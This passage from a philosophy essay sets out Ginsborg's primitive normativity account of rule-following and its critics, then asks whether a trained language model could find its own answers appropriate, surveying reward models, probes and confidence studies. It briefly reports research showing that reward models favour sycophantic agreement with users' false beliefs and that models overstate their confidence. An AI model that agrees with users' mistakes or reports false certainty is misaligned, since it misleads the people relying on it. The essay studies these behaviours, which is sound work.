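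Ginsborg's best option is the comparison with pain. We treat behaviour as evidence of many states of mind, so she would not be making an exception for this one. But a reductionist will want to know what the behaviour is evidence *of*, and Ginsborg can only repeat that it is the attitude of taking one's response to be appropriate. To that extent, it is fair of Verheggen to complain that Ginsborg does little to explain why the child understands and the parrot doesn't.

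Nothing in the account restricts the attitude to human beings. Ginsborg says only that an animal without any consciousness of normativity *could* share the child's natural tendencies. *Animal Normativity* (2019) uses her notion in one of two modest accounts of what normativity in other animals could consist in. The other is the conjecture that some creatures have simple "ought-thoughts", which are representations of how things should be or of how one should act. This gives researchers something fairly definite to look for, since a creature with these thoughts can represent a state of affairs that doesn't obtain as the one that should. Ginsborg's notion requires less of an animal, so it is easier to extend to a chimpanzee, but this also makes it harder to say on what grounds she withholds it from the parrot.

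### How practice could give a child a new concept

Ginsborg also has an argument for her account that is separate from its promised answer to the sceptic. Children seem to acquire concepts partly through activities like sorting and counting, and she thinks neither rival account can explain how.

If a child needs the concept green to separate the green spoons from the others, as a non-reductionist might suppose, then practice at sorting can only make her better at displaying a concept she already has, and we would have to explain in some other way how she acquired it. If sorting gives her only a parrot's ability to discriminate green things, it is hard to see why this ability should put her in a position to grasp the concept, unless grasping the concept just is having the ability. Ginsborg thinks the child has to "catch on" to what the green things have in common, and that to do this she must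 come to see them as in some sense belonging together. Ginsborg's normative element is meant to capture this idea of belonging.

The argument won't persuade a committed reductive dispositionalist, who thinks that grasping the concept *is* having the ability, perhaps along with some others. Ginsborg mentions this possibility but doesn't refute it. She needs a separate argument that a parrot which sorts perfectly still lacks the concept.

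The objection has more force against non-reductionists, because they have trouble explaining learning in general. Thornton draws on McDowell's contrast between the "space of reasons", in which people justify what they think and do, and the "realm of law", which natural science describes. A baby starts out in the realm of law and later enters the space of reasons. If a non-reductionist could describe each step, he would seem to have reduced the space of reasons to the realm of law, which he says is impossible. McDowell borrows Wittgenstein's remark that "light dawns gradually over the whole", and says that a child's dealings with language stop being blind responses as she works her way into a conception of the world. Thornton thinks the remark neatly summarises the fact that children learn a language but does little to explain how.

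McDowell can at least reject Ginsborg's claim that the sorting child must already have the concept, by saying that she sorts blindly at first and later with understanding. Similarly, a child who learns to swim by splashing about could not already swim. But we can describe the stages between splashing and swimming, in which she floats, then kicks, then learns when to breathe. Ginsborg can likewise describe a stage between blind sorting and grasp of a concept, in which the child still puts some spoons in the wrong box but finds some of her placements fitting. McDowell has no comparable description.

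Thornton also discusses Jerry Fodor's argument that nobody can learn concepts. Fodor, an American philosopher, held that people think in an inner language of mental representations.

1. Learning a concept is a rational process, unlike acquiring one by swallowing a pill or banging your head.
2. The only plausible process of this kind is forming hypotheses and testing them.
3. To learn the concept green in this way, you would have to test the hypothesis that it applies to all and only green things. You can't entertain that hypothesis unless you already have the concept green.
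4. So you can't learn the concept green.

Fodor applies the argument first to concepts that have no definition and then to all concepts. Thornton points out that the argument doesn't depend on Fodor's inner language, because anyone who tests a hypothesis must be able to think it.

Ginsborg's account suggests a way to reject step 2. Each time the child puts a green spoon in the box, the placing makes sense to her in light of the earlier ones, though she isn't testing a hypothesis about green things. This may not be enough to make the process *rational*, since she can't say what the spoons have in common. But it connects the exercise with the concept she ends up with, so her learning isn't like swallowing a pill.

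A child sorting by colour and one sorting by shape have the same sense that things belong together. If one is catching on to green and the other to square, that is because they tend to go on differently, and a parrot could have either tendency. So Ginsborg explains what turns an ability to discriminate into a concept, but not where the sense of belonging comes from. If practice teaches a child concepts only by way of that sense, it can't produce the sense from nothing, so the sense must be inborn or develop by itself as the child grows. Ginsborg would then have to admit one unlearned concept, which is a considerable improvement on the conclusion of Fodor's argument, that people learn no concepts.

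### Thornton's two readings

Ginsborg says that the counting child may lack any conception of what saying "42" after "40" has in common with saying "40" after "38". Thornton thinks this suggests a "no conception" reading of primitive normativity. But Ginsborg also says that the child may insist that "42" belongs after "40", which Thornton thinks allows for a "local conception".

On the no-conception reading, the numbers recited so far make "42" the appropriate one, whatever the child thinks she is doing. On the local-conception reading, she has a conception of what she is doing but can express it only by demonstrating and giving examples. Her conception may also be local in that it covers only part of what the adult concept covers. For example, she might be unable to count by twos beyond 100, or she might recognize the vivid greens of toys as green but be baffled by very dark greens or clear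 green glass.

He thinks Ginsborg holds the no-conception view and must hold it to answer the sceptic. She says you can know "125" is appropriate without knowing what you meant. If "125" had to be faithful to some conception you had earlier, however local, the sceptic could ask which conception that was. You could point only to a finite number of examples, which would fit many conceptions.

Thornton rejects the no-conception view because he thinks it erases the difference between following a rule intentionally and merely acting in accordance with it. The philosopher Julia Tanney is willing to accept something like this consequence. She imagines an untrained person who solves a Rubik's Cube. If this person entered a contest and produced the finished cube, we wouldn't withhold the prize on the grounds that she had merely acted in accordance with the rules. Tanney concludes that acting in accordance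 with the rules is sometimes enough. Thornton disagrees because he thinks the child's actions are normative only if they express some conception of what she is trying to do and might fail to do. If she has no such conception, he thinks there is no principled difference between her and the parrot.

Here Thornton wrongly assumes that if "42" belongs with the earlier numbers, it must have something in common with them. A reply can fit a question, and the last piece can fit a jigsaw, without the two having anything relevant in common. So the child can think that her answer belongs there without having any view about what her answers share. This seems to be what Ginsborg intends, and it gives the child more than we have to give the person with the cube, who might turn each face without thinking about whether the turn was right. It doesn't fully answer Thornton, since he wants the child to be *trying*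 to do something in particular, and she could sense that "42" fits without having any aim beyond going on.

Thornton himself adopts the local conception, but he acknowledges that it already belongs in the space of reasons and so can't help explain how a child first enters that space. It helps explain a later stage, when a child who already has a local grasp of green compares it with the way adults use "green" and tests whether their word expresses what she has grasped or something wider. Fodor's charge of circularity doesn't apply, since her local conception isn't yet the concept she is learning. But how she acquired that local conception is still unexplained. The local conception also offers no new answer to the sceptic, and Thornton says that anyone who adopts it must rely on a more direct rebuttal, such as McDowell's.

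Thornton's two readings therefore raise much the same problem as Miller's dilemma. If we credit the child with a conception of a rule, Ginsborg's view becomes a form of non-reductionism that lets understanding begin with a rudimentary conception. If we don't, Thornton thinks the child is no closer to following a rule than the parrot is.

### Failing by her own standard

*Concepts, Normativity, and Self-Knowledge*, a chapter about Ginsborg's account, is more critical. It derives from Kripke's dilemma a criterion that any attempt to explain having concepts in terms of normativity must meet. It then argues that two of Ginsborg's core claims each make her account fail this criterion, and concludes that primitive normativity offers no viable response to the dilemma.

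Ginsborg's complaints about her rivals suggest how such a charge might go. She faults each of them for explaining only the "ought" or only the behaviour, so she should be able to connect the two. She says that the child finds "42" fitting *because* her nature leads her to say it. But people's natures also lead them to bite their nails and scratch their heads, and they don't usually find these things a fitting response to what came before. Ginsborg doesn't explain why a disposition brings a sense of fit with it in one case and not in the other, so she too seems to leave a connection unexplained.

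Her connection is easier to accept than the non-reductionist's, which has to hold necessarily, since nobody could mean addition and confidently give the quum whenever the numbers were large. Hers is a contingent fact about human psychology that psychologists could try to explain. The necessary connection between meaning addition and tending to give sums then follows from her analysis, because the tendency is part of what it is to mean addition.

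### Reasons to prefer it to Stroud's or McDowell's view

Even an account that doesn't collapse may have no advantage over a simpler one. Ginsborg distinguishes "austere" non-reductionism from less austere, partly reductionist approaches. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks the austere kind leaves no room for constructive philosophy about meaning, whereas the less austere kind can explain meaning through a more basic idea of goal-directed human activity. With his no-motive objection, Miller in effect asks what we gain by adopting the less austere kind.

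Stroud and McDowell would say that the account gains nothing, because the sceptic never posed a real problem. Stroud thinks the sceptic makes an impossible demand for facts that someone could recognise without already understanding a language, and for rules that would tell her, given those facts, what it is correct to say. McDowell thinks the paradox disappears once we stop assuming that understanding a word involves interpreting it. Ginsborg agrees with much of this, since she also denies that meaning has to give a speaker instructions.

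The encyclopedia replies that a simpler version of the sceptic's question survives these points. We can drop all talk of instructions and interpretation and still ask what makes some uses of a word correct and others incorrect. Ginsborg tries to answer this question. McDowell might say that asking it is a symptom of the confusion he wants to cure, and for a reader who agrees with him, her account is unmotivated.

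Other philosophers besides Ginsborg make constructive proposals. Verheggen and William Child both defend forms of non-reductionism that aim to be informative about meaning. Wright treats the notion of judgment as basic and proposes that what you intend depends on your best judgment about what you intend. Extending his proposal to meaning offers an explanation of how you can know what you mean without evidence.

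Ginsborg may seem worse placed to explain this knowledge. You are aware of finding "125" fitting, but if you meant quaddition you would find "5" just as fitting. The difference lies in your disposition, and you cannot tell by introspection how you would respond to numbers you have never encountered. Ginsborg could reply that when you say "By 'plus' I mean addition", you use "addition" with the same disposition as "plus". The disposition picks out the same function for both words, so your statement is true without your having to check. This explains why such statements are safe, but it gives no reason to prefer Ginsborg's account, because a non-reductionist can say the same thing while treating meaning as a basic fact.

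Her account explains the connection between meaning and behaviour better than traditional non-reductionism does, and *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* presents this as the account's advantage. She can explain why confidently answering "5" later would count against your ever having meant addition, because you would turn out not to have had the required disposition. But the advantage depends on how well she can defend the claim that speakers have such dispositions. Her defence needs considerable repair for very large numbers and for people who regularly forget to carry.

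The argument from concept learning depends less on that defence. A child can come to see green spoons as belonging together even if nothing about her settles what she would say about a number ten billion digits long. Miller's claim that there is *no* motive for the account therefore seems too strong. Someone who wants to understand how children acquire concepts has a reason to take the account seriously, whether or not it defeats the sceptic.

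## Dispositions and preference signals in a trained language model

A language model is a program trained to predict text. Like Ginsborg's parrot, it has acquired steady tendencies through training, in its case to respond to words with words. These tendencies are the obvious candidate for the first half of her account, the disposition. Developers also commonly train chat models with a preference signal, a learned score that ranks one response above another. If anything in such a model corresponds to the second half, the sense that a response is appropriate, it may be this signal or a trace it leaves in the model.

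### Probabilities over the next word

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. After "68 plus 57 is", it might give "125" a probability of 0.9 and "5" a probability of 0.01. To produce a longer response, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

These probabilities are a lot like dispositions. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, fix a probability for "125" even after a question nobody has typed, much as the structure of a glass determines that it would break if struck. They are easier to investigate than a child's dispositions, because a researcher can return the model to the same state and try a different question. But they come in degrees. The program will produce "5" about once in a hundred tries if it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, but never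 if it always picks the most likely token.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) similarly compares what a model learns to a disposition, and points out that Kripke's sceptic can question either.

### How models go on from finite examples

Any number of functions can fit a finite set of examples perfectly and still differ on new cases. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, treat this as an elementary fact about machine learning, and it also makes quaddition possible. A learning method must therefore favour some of these functions over others, a tendency researchers call its inductive bias. Part of the bias comes from the range of functions the network can represent, and part from the procedure that adjusts its weights. Inductive bias plays the same role in a model as a second-order disposition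 does in Ginsborg's parrot, shaping how it extends its training to new cases.

Nobody fully understands this bias in large networks, which can fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data. A popular explanation is that training favours the simplest function that fits the data. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), Mingard and colleagues found that networks with randomly chosen weights are biased towards functions with short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity with success on new cases. Even if the explanation is right, simplicity would only be a cause of the network's going on one way, as the child's nature is a cause of her saying "42", and would not give the network a reason to do so.

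Barman and colleagues tested how well models generalize addition beyond their training examples. They fine-tuned several small models on 50,000 addition problems, using numbers up to a fixed length. They then tested each model on 2,000 new problems for each range of lengths, and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model and method | Longest numbers in training | Correct within that length | Correct at 1–2 digits longer | Correct at 3–4 digits longer |
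|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, plain text | 15 digits | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, added number features | 15 digits | 97.69% | 26.65% | 0.10% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain text | 20 digits | 76.12% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, added column positions | 20 digits | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |
| Lucie-7B, plain text | 30 digits | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |

The number features give the model extra information about the size and digits of each number. The column positions identify each digit's column but contain no information about carrying. Both helped, and the column positions helped a good deal.

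The researchers are too quick to conclude that the plus/quus problem predicts the collapse, because Kripke's sceptic makes no prediction about behaviour and would ask the same question about a model that never failed. The experiment does show that the plain Llama model had no disposition to give sums of 16-digit numbers when it had to answer directly. As the researchers admit, it doesn't show whether the model had trouble with the procedure of adding or only with representing longer numerals.

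They also gave larger models the procedure in the prompt and asked them to apply it one column at a time, writing out each step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 of 100 with 35-digit numbers. Only 24 of the 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct sequence of steps, so something other than the stated rule seems to have produced most of the correct answers.

Models can handle much longer problems than those they were trained on when training gives them suitable steps. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports that networks of two other kinds (Mamba and LSTM) learned from demonstrations of long addition that used an external tool at each stage. After training on numbers of at most five digits, they added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. Without the tool or the written steps, they generalized little or not at all to longer numbers. This resembles Warren's appeal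 to repeated simple steps in human addition.

The extensions that come naturally to a model can be surprising. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained models about the size of GPT-2, an early language model, on sums and differences of the digits 1 to 9. The symbol "0" appeared only inside answers such as "10". The models failed on problems like "2+6+0", but coped when the researchers held out a different digit. They improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples with zero, and models first trained on ordinary English with the arithmetic removed needed about half as many examples.

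Ginsborg separates a child's nature from her training, but this distinction is harder to make for a model. The network's design and learning procedure are like its nature, but in any later training, what the model has already learned plays the same role. The results of training also depend on chance. In the addition experiments in *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), changing the random seed, which sets the starting weights among other things, noticeably changed how well models added longer numbers.

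### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Preference training usually begins with a model that already follows instructions. The model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a person or another model picks the better one. Developers then fit a separate network, the reward model, which assigns a score r to each response. They adjust it so that the scores predict the choices:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

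The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1, and a difference of zero gives 0.5. If response a scores 2 and response b scores −1, the difference is 3 and the probability that a is preferred to b is about 0.95.

The fitting procedure gives a larger penalty when the annotator's choice had a lower predicted probability. If the annotator chose a, the penalty is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. If the annotator chose b, the penalty is about 3.05, and the procedure moves the two scores closer together. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle where the total penalty is low.

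The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 102 and 99 would give the same probability as 2 and −1, so a score of 2 alone doesn't mean that a response is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons rather than an absolute measuring device.

Developers then train the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that, ideally, this stage makes the new probability of a response proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(s × r), where s sets how strongly training favours high scores. If a and b were the only possible responses, each with an old probability of 0.5, the probability of a would rise to about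 0.95 with s = 1 and to more than 0.99 with s = 2.

### The reward implied by direct preference optimisation

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation, which dispenses with the separate reward model. Developers keep a frozen copy of the language model, called the reference model, and adjust the original directly so that preferred responses gain probability relative to the copy. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states the reward that this method implies, which in simpler notation is:

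r(a) = β ln(p_trained(a) / p_reference(a)) + c

Here β is a positive number that the developers choose, and c is the same for every response to a given prompt. Suppose β is 1 and the prompt is "What is 68 plus 57?"

1. Training raises the probability of "125" from 0.6 to 0.9. The ratio is 1.5, and ln 1.5 is about 0.41.
2. It lowers the probability of "5" from 0.1 to 0.01. The ratio is 0.1, and ln 0.1 is about −2.30.
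3. The constant c cancels when we subtract one score from the other. The scores therefore differ by ln 15, or about 2.71.
4. Putting this into the logistic function gives 15/16, so the implied probability of preferring "125" to "5" is about 0.94.

The implied reward measures how much training has changed a response's probability, not how likely the response now is. Suppose instead that "5" had gone from 0.001 to 0.01 while "125" again went from 0.6 to 0.9. The trained model would still be ninety times as likely to produce "125". But "5" would have the higher implied reward, because its probability grew tenfold, and the formula would give a probability of about 0.87 that "5" is preferred. So the preference signal can rank one response higher even when the model is much more disposed to give the other.

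### What stays outside the model

The reward model is a separate network that developers use during training. It normally plays no part when the trained language model answers a question. One exception, which Shapira and colleagues analyse, is best-of-N, a method in which the language model generates several responses, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

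Direct preference optimisation doesn't use a separate reward model. The reward it implies can't be calculated from the trained model alone, because it depends on how the trained model differs from the reference model.

Preference training changes a language model's weights, and so the probabilities of its responses. A teacher's smiles and frowns can likewise have a lasting effect on what a child tends to say. Whether the child also keeps some sense of which answers are good is a further question. Researchers can investigate the corresponding question for a language model by looking for internal states that track the quality of its responses.

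### High scores for wrong answers

Such states might track preference or correctness, which can differ. Reward models learn from people's choices, and people don't always choose the correct answer. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

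The researchers also tested whether these scores affect behaviour by picking the best-scoring of N responses. As N grew, this produced more agreement with false beliefs on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and more corrections on the other prompts.

Arithmetic is a fairer comparison with "plus", and errors there are rarer but still occur. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) reports that one reward model scored a wrong solution above the right one more than 12% of the time, though a later version did substantially better. Another made this error on 136 of 4,919 mathematics problems (2.76%). The error rate varies a lot between reward models, so a high score is reasonable evidence that a solution is correct but doesn't guarantee it.

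### Internal signals of correctness

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, looked for a signal of correctness inside Gemma 2 2B, a small model trained to follow instructions. They gave it three-digit additions such as "652+185" and recorded its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes before producing each token, at the equals sign just before the answer. They then trained probes on these states. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from hidden states.

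On 800 addition problems, half of which the model got wrong, probes could identify the first digit of the model's answer with about 92% accuracy in the last layers. Other probes could identify the first digit of the correct sum about as well, even when the model went on to give a wrong answer. Comparing the two probes' outputs predicted whether the model's first digit would be right with over 90% accuracy for most methods, where guessing would give 50%.

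A probe might do the addition itself if it can find the two numbers in the hidden states. Sun and colleagues checked this by training probes on an early layer. Those probes recovered the digits of both numbers almost perfectly, but probes could recover the sum only from much later layers, so they probably weren't adding. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the hidden states contain partial, noisy information about the correct result, which the model sometimes fails to use.

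The signal also seems to depend on the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes probes that predict, early in a model's reasoning, whether its final answer will be right. The probes worked largely by telling hard questions from easy ones, and they added little once the researcher controlled for difficulty. But they could still distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

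In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. The probe needed less than 1% of the numbers in a hidden state. They call these numbers "value neurons". Because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, they also tested what happens when value neurons are set to zero. They used a 7-billion-parameter model that answered 75.2% of a set of mathematics problems correctly. Setting the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero reduced accuracy to 20.3%, averaged over four layers tested separately. Setting the same number of randomly chosen neurons to zero left accuracy at 74.6%.

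The same change had little effect on recall of facts in the one layer where the researchers tested it. This suggests that the model needs these neurons for reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the neurons track how well the reasoning is going, because removing something else that reasoning depends on would also lower accuracy. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and mention that the chosen neurons may overlap with ones whose values are unusually large. The model had also learned from automatically checked answers, so even if its value neurons do carry an assessment, that assessment needn't come from anybody's preferences.

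### Confidence

A model's confidence can mean the probability it gives its answer, or the rating it produces when asked how sure it is. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured both in four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B. The models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In a separate pass, each model saw its own answer and rated its confidence in it on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

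Both measures helped predict which questions a model would decline. The rating did so independently of the probability, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also took the average difference in Gemma's hidden states between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence trials, then added it to or subtracted it from the hidden states while the model answered new questions. The model abstained less often when they added the difference and more often when they subtracted it.

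This is better evidence than a correlation would be that something inside the model affects whether it answers. But the researchers sorted trials by how far the best answer's probability exceeded the probability of abstaining, so the difference they added may include an inclination to abstain as well as confidence in the answer.

Language models often report their confidence inaccurately. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-following models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), models answered factual questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The study traced the inflated ratings to particular internal components, and adjusting these components made the ratings considerably more accurate.

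Language models seem to contain the information needed to rate their confidence more accurately. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers read an estimate of accuracy from a model's hidden states and pushed its stated confidence towards that estimate. This improved calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, by a factor of four to seven. So a model can report that it is nearly certain even when its hidden states contain a usable signal that its answer is doubtful.

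### Reports of internal states

A model that comments on its own answers may only be repeating the kind of comment found in its training data. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) deny that a model was introspecting when it described the process behind its own "creative" writing. They do see a minimal example of introspection in a second case, where a model correctly inferred its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly tokens are picked.

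Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried to rule out repetition by adding the representation of a known concept to a model's hidden states and looking at what the model then reported about those states. In some scenarios, models noticed that something had been added and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, though Lindsey stresses that the pattern across models was complex.

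In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that tests like this establish introspection. They found that models could not reliably distinguish a change to their hidden states from a change to their input text. A model may therefore be detecting that something is odd without detecting where. They also re-examined a test in which models predict labels derived from their own hidden states. Classifiers that saw only the input text did as well as the models, so success on that test doesn't require access to internal states.

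*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence that language models have information about themselves as mixed, and discusses two experiments with differing results. In the first, researchers trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and the results suggested that it had information about itself that its behaviour alone didn't provide. In the second, Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared their replies with the probabilities they assigned to those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. A model's report that a sentence is acceptable may therefore reflect what such models generally learn about English and reveal little about what that model is disposed to produce.

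## Whether a trained model could find its own response appropriate

Suppose a user asks a chat model for 68 plus 57, and it answers "125". The user suggests that it should have said "5", and the model replies that 125 is right. If a child did this, Ginsborg would count it as a sign that the child finds "125" appropriate. A brief search in October 2026 found no published work that applies her account to AI systems. Applying it to the model therefore extends the account in a way Ginsborg might not accept.

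The table compares four signals that researchers can measure in or around a model with the five features of the attitude Ginsborg attributes to the counting child.

| Feature of the attitude | Reward model | Implied reward | Internal signal of correctness | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns the subject's own response in its context | No, it scores another network's responses | Partly, it compares the model's probabilities before and after training | Yes, in some experiments | Yes |
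| Has normative content | No | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Rests on no recognised rule | Trivially | Trivially | Trivially | Unclear |
| Belongs to the subject, who can voice it or act on it | No | No | Doubtful | Partly |
| Accompanies the response without producing it | No | No, it only describes a change in the disposition | Doubtful | Mostly |

"Trivially" means that the signal rests on no recognised rule only because it doesn't involve recognising anything.

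### Reward and approval

A reward model has no response of its own to find fitting. Its scores are more like an adult's praise of a child, which comes from outside the child and changes what she tends to do. Ginsborg distinguishes a sense of fit even from the child's pleasure at the prospect of approval, and the reward is still less like a sense of fit, since the child at least feels the pleasure herself.

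The reward model has only learned to predict the annotators' choices. Annotators often choose the answer they find fitting, but the model can predict this without having a sense of fit itself. Similarly, someone who had studied enough recordings could predict which jokes a Finnish audience will laugh at without finding any of them funny. Annotators also choose for other reasons. They might prefer "42, and well done for getting this far!" to a plain "42", although the compliment doesn't make the number fit any better. Shapira and colleagues also found that reward models often give higher scores to agreement with a user's mistake.

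The fact that a model was trained on rewards does not show that it lacks the attitude. Ginsborg's child also learns from encouragement and correction, and reinforcement may work the same way in her as in the parrot. If we dismissed the chat model's "125" because developers had only trained it to get high scores, we would have to dismiss the child's "42" for a similar reason.

The implied reward that direct preference optimisation uses in place of a reward model fails for a different reason. It only describes how a disposition has changed, and Ginsborg's account requires something in addition to the disposition. Similarly, comparing how readily a child says "42" in January and in March would show her progress, but the comparison wouldn't be a view she holds about 42.

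### Signals inside the model

An internal signal is a better candidate because it is present when the model answers. Sun and colleagues' work on addition suggests that a model's hidden states may contain information that an answer is wrong just before the model gives it.

Ginsborg has reason to find this unconvincing, since she denies that a subpersonal representation of the add-two rule could be the child's basis for taking "42" to fit. A signal of correctness may also be only part of the mechanism.

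This shows that finding a signal isn't enough to establish that the model has the attitude, but it doesn't show that the model lacks it. The child's sense of fit presumably depends on something in her brain too, and locating it would not show that she never found "42" fitting. In her case we already know whose sense of fit it is, because she is the one who looks puzzled when we suggest "43". With a model, it is harder to say what the subject would be. It might be the network, which can carry on many unrelated conversations at once, or a single conversation, or the assistant character that the network plays.

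The signal may also have the wrong content. It tracks whether an answer is the sum, and so whether it is correct given what "plus" means, whereas Ginsborg's attitude concerns whether the answer fits the earlier uses, whatever they meant. The two coincide for ordinary sums, so experiments with those sums can't distinguish them. A model could also carry information about whether an answer is appropriate without having a view on it, just as a tree's rings carry information about its age without the tree having a view on its age.

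Ginsborg's child finds "42" fitting, but that isn't why she says it. By contrast, if the "value neurons" that Xu and colleagues identified assess a model's reasoning, they also seem to help produce it, since accuracy fell sharply without them. A signal that doesn't affect the model's first answer, but does affect how it responds when someone challenges that answer, would be closer to the attitude Ginsborg describes. Neither of these experiments tested for such a signal.

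When a model states its confidence in its own answer, it is rating how likely the answer is to be true, which is different from finding the answer appropriate. You can be nearly certain that a battle took place in 1415 without finding that the date fits anything you have said before, and a shy child may find "42" fitting but doubt that it is what the teacher wants. Confidence ratings help predict which questions a model will decline, but they are often inaccurate.

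I think the best candidate for a model finding its own response appropriate would be a confidence rating that depends on an internal signal, like the ratings that researchers corrected with an estimate from the hidden states. The rating would be about the model's own answer, the model could give it when challenged, and it needn't have helped to produce the answer. But it would only estimate how likely the answer is to be right. A model could make that estimate without finding the answer appropriate, just as a forecaster can think rain is likely without thinking that it ought to rain.

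### Surprise and insistence as evidence

Ginsborg takes the child's surprise at "43", and the child's insistence that 42 "came next" or "belonged", as evidence that the child finds 42 appropriate. The same words are much weaker evidence when a chat model produces them. Its training text contains many exchanges in which one person suggests a wrong answer and another insists on the right one. A good text predictor can produce the second person's part whether or not it finds any answer appropriate.

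Children, like trained models, learn the word "belongs" from other people. But a small child has heard few conversations about why 42 comes after 40, and her puzzled look and the way she reaches for the ten-unit rod don't come from anything she has heard. We also know from our own experience what it is to find "42" fitting, and she is the same kind of creature as we are.

A fluent explanation is an especially poor guide, because a model may be able to state a rule that it can't apply. Barman and colleagues therefore tested separately whether models could produce an abstract expression and whether they could apply it to new values. Ginsborg's child, by contrast, can go on correctly without being able to state a rule.

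To rule out imitation, researchers could study systems that have never seen human text. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes artificial agents that started without a language and learned to communicate because a shared task rewarded it. They came to use their signals regularly, as if following a rule for encoding their own state with a particular token, though nobody had stated this rule and the agents didn't represent it as one. The result supports the first half of Ginsborg's account, since the agents acquired a disposition to use signals regularly, but it doesn't show that any agent found its signal fitting. We would have better evidence of that if the agents treated a partner's deviant signal differently from one that was only rare.

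With language models, an experiment could try to separate a sense of fit from other things that resemble it. It might go like this.

1. Give a model a transcript of a careless pupil who counts by twos but keeps slipping onto odd numbers. If the model now gives "43" a higher probability than "42" after "40", look for an internal state that still favours "42". Such a state would not just be an expectation.
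2. Look for the same state in a model that has had no preference training. If it is there too, it isn't just a prediction of what annotators like.
3. Replace counting with an invented word, and show the model a few uses of it without a definition. If the state still favours one way of continuing, the model isn't simply recalling a rule that its training text spells out.
4. Let the model use the invented word, then suggest a different use, and see whether changing the state changes its reply. The test should also include a classifier that sees only the text, because Singh and colleagues found that such classifiers did as well as models on one supposed test of introspection.

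A state that passed all these tests would be much harder to dismiss than a model's insistence that it is right, because it would concern the model's own response in its context and the model could act on it when challenged. The experiment would show that the state does some of what a sense of fit does in people, but not that it has normative content.

### Whether a model's words mean anything

Philosophers disagree about whether language models mean anything or follow rules, and a partial dispositionalist would agree with each side on some points. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* from the premises that an output has a literal meaning only if it comes from a system with the right intentions, and that language models can't have such intentions.

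They support the first premise with cases like this one. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge her statement false, so her intention seems to settle what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the point applies to every word, because any string of marks could have endlessly many interpretations. The intentions can be implicit, so it is enough if Sita's thought about a flying animal explains why she says "bat".

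To support the second premise, they point out that a model works with numbers that stand for fragments of text. "Bat" gets the same numbers whether it means the animal or the equipment, and training only teaches the model to predict the next fragment. The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks, because the model's later layers compute different hidden states for a word depending on the words around it.

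Hattiangadi and Schoubye think we find the model's outputs meaningful because we pretend that a competent speaker produced them. They call the result "ersatz meaning". We would do the same if an ant crawling in the sand happened to trace Sita's sentence.

A partial dispositionalist would agree that conforming to a pattern isn't enough for meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye illustrate this with "and". A model's use of the word may conform perfectly to the rules for drawing inferences with it, but an electrical gate that is on only when both its inputs are on has the same structure. They say such a structure expresses "and" only if it connects propositions, and that a model's outputs don't express propositions.

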